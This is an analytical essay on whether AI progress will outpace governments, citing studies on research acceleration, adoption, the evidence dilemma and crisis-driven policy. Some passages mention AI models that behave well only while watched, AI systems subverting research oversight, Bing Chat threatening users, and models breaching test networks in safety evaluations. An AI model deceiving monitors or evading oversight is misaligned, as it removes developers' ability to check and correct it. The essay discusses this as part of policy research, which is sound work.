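Many specialists in AI policy share the pessimists' expectations about speed. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed a panel of them in 2024 using a Policy Delphi. In an ordinary Delphi survey, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and move towards a shared forecast. A Policy Delphi is also meant to bring out their disagreements.

The researchers invited 203 people, of whom 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Most participants were academics, staff of think tanks and other non-profits, or officials of the Commission and Parliament. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and only one answered the second.

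In the first round, 81% of the panel thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. The rest were neutral. Most of the panel (86%) called this outcome undesirable or very undesirable. Although 86% also wanted strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade, only 28% thought it likely.

The 81% represents 18 people, and those who study AI governance for a living may be quicker than others to see gaps in it. The statement also combined two claims, that governments will fall behind and that gaps will follow. One participant rejected the link between them, arguing that regulation is meant to set out the values new technologies must respect and so need not keep up with each one. Another pointed out that the AI Act took years to draft and many people still thought it rushed.

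In the second round, participants considered what would keep the AI Act useful as AI changes. The largest share, 84%, said it was important that the AI Office and national authorities have enough resources, and 78% said the same of updates that the Commission can make without repeating the full legislative procedure. 61% thought a definition of AI that isn't tied to a particular technology was important, and 50% chose regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that how long a law stays useful depends less on its wording than on whether authorities have the means and the will to enforce it.

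The Act's history since then partly supports them, because much of its delay arose after legislators had finished. But only 55% of the panel rated the process of writing standards with industry as important, and missing standards were later one of the EU's main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

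## Whether AI's effects will outrun institutions

A rule that takes six years to make is late only if the harm comes sooner. Premise 1 of the pessimistic argument is that serious harm could follow new AI capabilities within months or a few years. METR's doubling times measure what models can do on test tasks, so they do not establish this premise. Some researchers expect AI to compress a century of technological change into a decade, while others expect its effects to take decades because the firms and agencies that would use AI are also slow to change.

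### A century of technology in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine every discovery and invention of the century after 1925 arriving within ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier decision.

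If human thought had also sped up tenfold, history would just have run faster. The danger comes from the things that don't speed up, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Many institutions also follow fixed schedules. During the COVID pandemic, the FDA held its key meeting on emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A government could shorten the notice period in advance, but committee members would still need time to understand the evidence.

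MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like the compressed century once AI systems can do almost all the thinking that research requires. They consider this likely within two decades and fairly likely within years. They estimate that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. They call this 600 times faster, comparing yearly growth of 2,400% with 4%. Measured by doubling time, about 2.6 months versus 18 years, it is about 80 times faster.

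More research effort does not bring proportionally more progress, however. In simplified notation, their model is

growth rate of *T* ∝ *N*^0.75 / *T*^2.4

where *T* is the level of technology, *N* is the total research effort and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, so that ten times the effort gives only 5.6 times the speed. Dividing by *T*^2.4 allows for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances.

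To make technology grow ten times as fast for a decade, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year. That annual growth compounds to another 29-fold over the decade, for a total increase of roughly 620-fold. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the current rate.

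The margin is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the growth estimates were far too high. The conclusion depends more on whether extra thinking remains useful when researchers also need laboratories, equipment and patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. But they also try a more pessimistic model, in which additional researchers soon run out of useful work. In that model, the ten-million-fold increase makes technology grow only about 13 times as fast as today, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case is no longer clear.

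They also point out that a century's worth of progress need not include every field, since mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lagged. This makes the compressed century more plausible but less of a problem for some institutions. A century of progress in pure mathematics, for example, would give a drug regulator little extra work. The fields that matter most for premise 1 are those whose results can do harm quickly, such as finding flaws in software.

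### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

AI already helps to develop better AI, but the effect could fade or feed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no staff or computing power. In their main calculation, this happens if

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the return to research effort, *b* is how much a more capable model adds to that effort, and *c* is how much better algorithms improve the models. From existing data they put *a* at about 1 and *c* at about 6.5, so *b* has to exceed roughly 0.15.

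They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%. The company's best models had gained 16 points since February 2025, and its engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower.

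The result is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect is getting stronger. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. AI progress can still be fast below the threshold, because developers are adding staff and computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues present little evidence about governments. They list institutional inertia among the possible consequences of an acceleration, but do not model it or estimate how far institutions would fall behind. They also describe the opposite effect, in which public resistance slows AI. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

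Their distinction between narrow and broad capabilities is more useful for testing premise 1. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while the messier abilities that most jobs require improve slowly. Such an acceleration might have little effect on employment for years but could greatly affect cyberattacks, which depend heavily on programming skill and usually give the attacker a clear sign of success or failure.

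*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) considers whether people could keep control of AI research. It defines an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If a company's staff can check 1,000 code changes a week and AI systems raise the number of changes from 1,000 to 5,000, staff will miss 4,000 of them unless the company improves its checking. AI could also make oversight easier, because AI systems leave detailed records of their work and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept for themselves.

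Chan and colleagues say that responses to new technology already take years and may not speed up along with AI, although rapid progress might push policymakers to act. They propose ways to measure automation and oversight but report no measurements of their own, so their paper explains how a developer could lose control of its research but doesn't show that any developer is doing so.

### AI as a normal technology

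Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that AI's effects will be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that it will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They divide the process into four stages:

- Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model.
- Innovation turns the method into products.
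- Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new working practices, norms and laws.

Benchmarks mostly measure invention, while AI's effects on society depend on later stages such as adoption. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and hired workers.

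Organisations have reason to move even more slowly where mistakes can kill. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis.

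AI can also be widely used without being used for much of people's work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours involved it. Those figures are out of date because use has grown a great deal, but counting users can still give a misleading impression of how much work has changed.

Institutional inertia partly undermines the pessimistic argument that AI's effects will outrun institutions, because it delays not only regulators but also the hospitals, banks and ministries whose use of AI could harm people. If hospitals take eight years to adopt a kind of system, a rule that takes four years will arrive in time.

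Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could be adopted too quickly for regulators to keep up, though in 2025 they had seen no example of this in consequential work. They think slow regulation is a problem even at today's speeds. Their analysis excludes military AI.

Adoption may also be slow only the first time. Liu points out that robots require capital, safety certification and changes to the workplace, but once these are in place, improvements can spread through software updates. A warehouse that spent five years installing robots might get a much more capable model overnight. People who use a chatbot every day don't have to adopt it again when the developer replaces the model.

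Proponents of the slow view have since clarified its limits. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the view holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. He adds that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect people and organisations to limit the speed of change, and they criticise company heads who predict a compressed century. But they also write that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". MacAskill and Moorhouse would agree, so the two camps differ mainly on how soon institutions have to be ready.

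### Harms that need adoption and harms that do not

The disagreement narrows over particular harms. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain that slow adoption supports their argument about jobs but not the one about misuse. A company has to reorganise its work before it can replace most of its staff with AI, but a criminal who wants to break into that company needs only a capable model and some skill in using it.

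| Harm | What has to happen first | What could slow or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses across the economy | Many firms reorganise their work around AI | Costs, habits, regulation |
| Unfair hiring or lending | Employers or banks give AI a say in decisions | Existing law, caution about liability |
| Biological attack | A group gets help from AI, then obtains materials, equipment and practical skill | Checks on DNA orders and dangerous materials |
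| Cyberattack | One attacker gets a capable model | Model safeguards, better-protected computers |
| Loss of control inside a developer | The developer gives a capable model access to its systems | Monitoring, limits on access |

Biological attacks fall in between. They don't require society to adopt AI, but attackers still have physical work to do, which gives governments several chances to stop them.

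The two views remain furthest apart on loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to perform well in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that a system that misread its instructions would fail early. They call catastrophic loss of control "speculative", meaning that further research might show that the risk is zero. Their argument about early failure is weaker if a model behaves properly only while it is being watched. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

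They also wrote in 2025 that AI's risks come mainly from its use in society rather than from its development. The Hugging Face breach is a counterexample, since it began in an internal OpenAI test and affected another company. The breach was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that an AI system can harm outsiders before any customer adopts it.

### Jobs and cyberattacks in 2026

AI's effects on employment have been modest so far. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed in spring 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite Yotzov and colleagues' survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

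Young workers may be an exception. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no fall in total employment there. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, which suggests that something other than AI is at least partly responsible. These findings roughly fit the slow view, with a possible early effect on people whom firms have not yet hired, since a firm can stop recruiting much faster than it can reorganise.

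Cyber capabilities have changed much faster. In April 2026 an AI model first defeated the smaller and more weakly defended of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks. Less than eight months later, on 1 December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network without human help, in every run they completed. The EU moved unusually quickly on its ban on nudification apps, but still needed slightly longer than that to get from Parliament's amendments to the start date.

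The test shows what the models can do, but not that attacks on real companies would succeed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal would have to get around the safeguards or wait for a model of similar ability that anyone can download and modify. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that such models are only months behind the best closed ones.

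Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic about defence. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding certain software flaws, and defenders benefited because they could use the tools on their own systems first. This precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, and the models in the institute's test carried out the whole sequence. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

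How long those organisations are exposed depends on how soon attackers get a capable model and how long the organisations take to secure their computers. Suppose attackers will get one in four months and a hospital needs 18 months to find the money and do the work. The hospital is then exposed for 14 months. Holding the model back for another three months would reduce this to 11. Helping the hospital finish in ten months would reduce it to six without holding the model back.

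Kapoor and Narayanan prefer strengthening defences to restricting models, partly because restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. But better defences require legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of organisations to act on warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government is bad at this and blame decades of accumulating veto points and procedures. So on cyberattacks, the leading advocates of the slow view accept much of premises 1 and 2. They disagree with the pessimists about whether governments can improve (premise 4).

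### What would settle the disagreement

Evidence on jobs should become clearer over time, but researchers would need to track how many hours people use AI for important work, and whether firms that use it heavily employ fewer people than similar firms that don't. The view that AI's effects will arrive slowly would be hard to defend if hospitals or banks handed consequential decisions to AI within a year or two of a new capability, or if the employment gap spread from young workers to experienced ones.

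Developers could directly test the claim about accelerating research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial in which some researchers would get a more capable AI model than others. If a one-point gain on the capabilities index repeatedly raised research productivity by more than 15%, their model would predict self-sustaining acceleration. Companies could also publish how they divide their research spending between staff and different uses of computing power, which would replace some of the guesses in the calculation.

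Information about cyberattacks is harder to get. The important question is whether ordinary organisations can protect themselves in the time between a model's first success in a test and its use in serious attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that researchers knew strikingly little about how attackers actually use AI, and that the main public database of AI incidents relied on news reports. Few reported attacks could therefore mean that attacks are rare or that victims don't report them.

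A long period without a loss of control would prove little about future risk if each new model differs greatly from the last. Smaller incidents inside companies come closest to direct evidence. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of cases where AI systems subvert the research process, and of how much companies rely on AI for high-stakes decisions. An increase in both would suggest that developers were giving AI more authority while losing the ability to check it.

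## Whether acting late is worse than acting early

Confidential incident reports might take years to give a clear picture of AI's risks. According to premise 5 of the pessimistic argument, governments should not wait that long, because a late response is worse than an early mistaken one. Whether that is true depends mainly on whether the harm caused by delay is harder to undo than the damage caused by a mistaken rule.

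### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge set out his dilemma in the 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know enough about its effects to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

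A hospital, for example, can decide today whether to let an AI system schedule its operations, but it can't foresee everything that will go wrong. If it adopts the system, then in ten years it may know what goes wrong but have nobody left who can schedule operations without it.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". His case studies included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. Such projects have high control costs because they take a long time to build, come in large units, and need a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure.

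Frontier AI shares some of these features. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a small number of models support services in healthcare, finance and education, according to Bengio and colleagues. However, a developer can within hours withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Like technologies, laws can become hard to change because of path dependence. People who want early rules for AI fear that the technology will become too entrenched to change, and their opponents fear the same thing about the rules.

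### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues restate the problem for AI as the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before there is enough evidence and perhaps acting too late. Collingridge worried that the technology would become entrenched. In the newer version, the risks are that an ineffective early rule becomes entrenched, or that waiting allows harm in the meantime.

Evidence about AI is slow to arrive partly because some problems appear only in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included unsafe medical advice and support for conspiracy theories. Yet the models scored about as well as more reliable ones on standard tests, so a regulator who looked only at those scores would have seen no reason to act.

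The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that they published an early update to the first *International AI Safety Report* because the field was moving too fast for one report a year.

The report recommends no particular policy. Xavier recommends "adaptive governance", in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise their rules. This would resolve much of the dilemma if governments could revise rules easily, but critics of early regulation doubt that they can.

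### Early rules can fix on the wrong target

*How Not to Embarrass the Future*, by the legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025), argues that policymakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long. It calls statutes "sticky" because even a badly designed law tends to survive once companies have reorganised around it and some people have gained an interest in keeping it.

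Their main AI example is the computing-power threshold. Bills in California and New York relied on it to limit extra duties to the very largest models. As developers use more computing power, many more models exceed it than legislators intended. A threshold that misses some dangerous models may therefore also cover many harmless ones.

California's flammability rule for furniture, adopted in 1975 and not replaced until 2013, is an older example of a mistake that spread. Manufacturers met the rule by adding flame-retardant chemicals, and because California is a large market, the rule in effect became a national standard. Only later did people understand how the chemicals harmed people's health.

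These examples show that early rules can do lasting damage, but Dickinson and Frazier do not count how often hasty and late rules go wrong or compare the damage. Statutes are also easier to change than the two suggest, at least in simple matters, since the EU changed the AI Act's dates in under eight months. Legislators can also add a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless they renew it. Dickinson and Frazier recommend such clauses but doubt that politicians will have the patience to use them.

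Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case. Courts already apply general standards such as reasonable care, so someone defamed by a chatbot can sue without a new AI law, and each trial brings out facts about what went wrong. This works best when harms are limited and easy to trace. Bengio and colleagues warn that harms from AI can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that model developers, application builders and users share responsibility for them. A court also cannot make a developer pay the full cost of a catastrophe if that cost exceeds the developer's assets. Dickinson and Frazier accept targeted, temporary statutes for new risks that affect society as a whole, so they are closer to the pessimists on the gravest risks than on everyday ones.

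### Waiting yields information

Regulators often delay on purpose. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries, says they do so to balance safety against innovation and to see what a technology becomes. A rule written too soon may be too strict or too lax, and the work is wasted if the product fails. But Margan doubts that waiting suits AI, because it may change again while officials are still drafting a rule, and they could wait indefinitely for it to mature.

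Fast progress can nevertheless strengthen the case for waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses a company deciding when to adopt AI. If the company builds its operations around this year's model, it may struggle to switch to a much better one next year. The faster it expects models to improve, the more it may gain by waiting or running a small trial first. A legislature could reason the same way about detailed rules for today's models. But a government that waits may leave other people exposed to harm, whereas a company mainly gives up its own profits.

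The same reasoning can justify slowing the technology down. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, where people discover a technology's effects by using more of it, from learning by waiting, where they discover effects simply because time passes. In the paper's model, nobody can scale a technology back once it has spread. Going slowly has an "option value" because it preserves the chance to stop if bad news arrives.

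As a simplified example, suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it brings 10 units of benefit a year for the next ten years, but if it is dangerous, releasing it causes 500 units of permanent harm.

| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release it now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, release it only if safe | 0.9 × 90 | 81 |
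| Wait a year, learn nothing, release it anyway | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 | 31 |

Waiting gains 41 units if it reveals the truth and loses 9 if it reveals nothing. Waiting is therefore worth much more if somebody uses the time to investigate.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, within their model, the best policy is an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how fast a company may scale up and adjusts the cap as information comes in. It protects society even when the company knows more than the regulator or cares less about harm to others. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap, and it uses no data about AI.

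The value of information therefore supports delaying whichever step is harder to reverse. A legislature can repeal a duty to report incidents, whereas nobody can retrieve a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. But a law that breaks up an industry may be harder to reverse than the release of one more chatbot.

### Consultation and veto points protect people

Rules take a long time partly because many people have a say in them. US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and consider them before issuing the final rule. People who disagree with the result may be more willing to accept it because they had a chance to object.

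Collingridge supported this kind of process. He drew on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that the people affected by a decision avoid the worst mistakes of central planning by continually adjusting to one another. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto.

Vetoes also make power harder to abuse. A minister who could switch off any AI system within a day could use that power against a dangerous model, but also against a system that was helping journalists investigate the ministry.

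However, a veto protects whatever already exists, including a harmful product that no rule covers. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge never explained how to identify everyone a technology will affect, or how to make sure they have any influence. The people most at risk may therefore not have a veto.

When a legislature has too many veto points, decisions can also move to bodies with fewer. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites scholars who connect gridlock in Congress with presidents' growing use of executive orders and agency rules. A slow legislature did not prevent a hasty decision in June 2026, when a single department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. A government could keep more of the legislature's protection against hasty decisions by letting officials act immediately under an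 order that lapses unless the legislature confirms it.

### Fast rules favour those already in the room

Legislators who have a few days to write a rule will probably ask the people they already know. The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, who studied 181 AI bills in US states, writes in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025) that state lawmakers knew something of what companies wanted but found it difficult to learn what the public wanted. Parinandi adds that politicians in both parties see AI as an investment opportunity and have let industry shape much of the debate.

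A slow consultation gives other groups time to contribute. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies overwhelm officials with technical material.

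But these figures cover only what people submitted, and officials may have ignored it. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have a disproportionate influence on final rules. In a separate study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The sample behind these figures also leaves out 10,452 short comments, about 80% of them from individuals, because such comments rarely contain much substance. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether slow procedures help ordinary people.

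Some people welcome the law's slowness because companies cannot capture a rule that does not exist. Long's *AI v. the Law* contrasts this view with the fear that gaps in the law will gradually erode the rule of law. But a company can also use the time without rules to make itself hard to regulate. In the "too big to ban" strategy, which Margan associates with the taxi firm Uber, a company expands quickly where the law is unclear, then relies on its many users to lobby for rules that suit it. Delay and haste can both favour powerful companies, so how quickly officials act matters less here than whether they seek out people who would not otherwise be heard.

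### How demands for evidence delay action

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that governments need evidence but warns against demanding too much of it before acting. Industries have used such demands to postpone regulation of tobacco, acid rain, ozone-destroying chemicals and fossil fuels.

One paper likens a recent statement about AI regulation to older ones about smoking and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence.

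The resemblance does not show that Newsom was wrong. People remember the delays over tobacco and fossil fuels because the harms turned out to be real. To judge how often demanding evidence is a mistake, researchers would also need cases in which the harm never occurred. Casper and colleagues give a stronger argument, explaining why the available evidence is likely to understate some risks even if nobody is trying to delay action.

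Companies choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can detect a model's openly hostile statements about a group of people more readily than its subtler associations.

A good record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a 10% chance of exploding on each flight would still have a 39% chance of completing nine.

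Much of the research comes from the companies that regulation would affect, or from academics with ties to them. Genus and Stirling mention an early case of what can happen when a few experts dominate a field. In the 1930s, the findings of Robert Kehoe, the top expert on lead, became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure.

Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy, in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues find the article's recommendations too vague to guide anyone and add that five of the seventeen had undisclosed industry ties. Many of the same people have since listed such ties in their joint work.

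In 2025 Bommasani's group urged policymakers to speed up the production of evidence rather than wait passively for it. The group wanted them to encourage tests before a model's release, monitor its effects afterwards and protect independent researchers from legal action. It also wanted researchers to measure how much AI adds to the risk from existing tools such as search engines. These measurements would help governments avoid restricting AI for dangers that would exist without it.

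### Early rules that produce information

Some rules help resolve the evidence dilemma. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A lack of evidence may justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will supply some of the missing evidence.

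They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted only one, a public AI institute. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that China, the EU and the United States had all begun to introduce measures that generate evidence, but that it was too early to know how useful they would be.

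Legal duties to keep records matter because companies otherwise have a reason to avoid keeping them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help an opponent in court. If the law requires developers to document risks, they can no longer protect themselves by writing nothing down. The records would also strengthen the common-law approach, since a court can judge whether a company took reasonable care only if it can find out what the company knew.

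Dickinson and Frazier object that disclosure rules create only the appearance of oversight unless the government also pays for experts who can evaluate what companies disclose. They compare such rules to the environmental impact statements required for many US projects. These statements cost an average of $250,000 to $2 million each, although auditors found little information about their costs and benefits.

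Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are usually much lighter than substantive ones, and that leading developers have already promised to do some of what the list requires. They think the worst a badly drafted registration rule could do is create some unnecessary paperwork. Their argument is convincing for registration, but less so for independent risk assessments, which take skilled people a long time. They also address the worry that reporting will lead to stricter regulation, arguing that this would happen because policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

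The two camps therefore agree on much of what governments should do first. They disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts a model, and about what to do if that evidence would arrive too late.

### How early the work has to start

A government that needs two years to respond has to start two years before the danger arrives. If a response takes *L* months and a capability doubles every *d* months, the capability will double *L*/*d* times while the government works. To finish in time, the government must start when the capability is at

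2^(−*L*/*d*)

of the dangerous level. METR's latest estimate for time horizons gives a *d* of 3.6 months, while seven months is the slow end of the range that the United Nations panel cites. The table shows how far capability can have advanced when work begins.

| Time the response takes | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% of the dangerous level | 74% |
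| 12 months | One tenth | 30% |
| 24 months | About one hundredth | About one eleventh |
| 48 months | About one ten-thousandth | About one 116th |

Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous when they can complete tasks of 200 hours. If the government takes two years to respond and the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would have to start when models could complete tasks of about two hours. The best models had passed that level by August 2025. If the government waited until models reached 200 hours, they could complete tasks about 100 times as long by the time its measure took effect.

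The calculation assumes steady growth. If officials plan for a doubling time of seven months and the true figure is 3.6, the danger arrives after about 12 months and the response is a year late. If they make the opposite mistake, the response is ready almost two years early. Their plan fails entirely if a new method produces a sudden jump.

It also assumes that somebody knows what level of capability is dangerous. If the true level differs from the estimate by a factor of *k*, the right starting date moves by *d* × log₂ *k* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. A fourfold error moves the date by about seven months if capability doubles every 3.6 months, and by 14 months if it doubles every seven. Faster growth shortens the warning but makes an error in the estimate matter less. More seriously, danger may not depend on any single measure. A model's time horizon does not show whether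 criminals can obtain the model or whether hospitals have secured their computers.

The calculation says when to start if the danger is real, but starting early also means starting on weak evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that an early response would prevent, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Acting early is better on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

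*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If *H* is 90 and *C* is 10, a government should act once the danger is more than 10% likely. If *C* is 60, for instance because a false alarm would lead to a rule that keeps useful medical systems off the market, the government should wait until the danger is more than 40% likely. By then, a response that takes two years may come too late. This simple formula leaves out the downsides of responding when the danger is real and what the government could learn by waiting.

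Splitting the response into stages eases the conflict. Drafting rules, hiring testers and writing standards might take 18 of the 24 months, leaving six for companies to comply. Preparation would still have to begin at one hundredth of the dangerous level, but the government could wait until capability reached about a third of that level before imposing requirements on anyone. Capability would have doubled five times by then, so officials would have much more evidence, and a false alarm would have wasted little beyond the preparation.

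Premise 5 is therefore convincing for preparation and for duties that are easy to reverse. It is much weaker for burdensome restrictions, which can do more damage than a delay if the feared harm is unlikely or easy to repair. Even a staged plan requires a quick final decision, because six months is too short if legislators need another two years to agree on the restriction.

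## Whether a crisis brings a fast response

Legislators sometimes agree within weeks of a disaster on a restriction that would normally take them two years. Premise 4 of the pessimistic argument is that crises will not close the gap between AI and the public response to it. Past crises only partly support this. They have often sped governments up, though some led to bad laws and others changed very little.

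### Policy windows and focusing events

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why a proposal can wait for years and then pass suddenly. He drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. In his account, officials come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and elections and public opinion change what politicians are willing to do. These developments are largely independent. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide. It usually closes soon, because attention moves on, the people in office change, or officials feel they have dealt with the problem.

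Many proposals are older than the problem they end up addressing. Kingdon noticed that advocates of urban public transport presented it as a solution to traffic jams, then to air pollution, and then to energy shortages. An AI crisis could likewise help pass a bill written for another purpose.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the disasters that open some of these windows. These focusing events, as he called them, are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, and become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Officials and interest groups therefore have little chance to keep the matter among themselves. But he found that their effects differed. After US earthquakes, organised scientists and engineers pressed Congress to reduce future damage. There were few such advocates after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed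 relief.

A harm that builds up gradually may never produce a focusing event. For example, if employers hand over more and more hiring decisions to AI, there may be no particular day when the harm began.

### Chatham House's case for preparing

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to international agreements on AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March report from the British think tank Chatham House. They think such agreements are close to impossible at present. The United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. Smaller powers worry about losing access to the technology, and international bodies cannot enforce rules against the United States or China.

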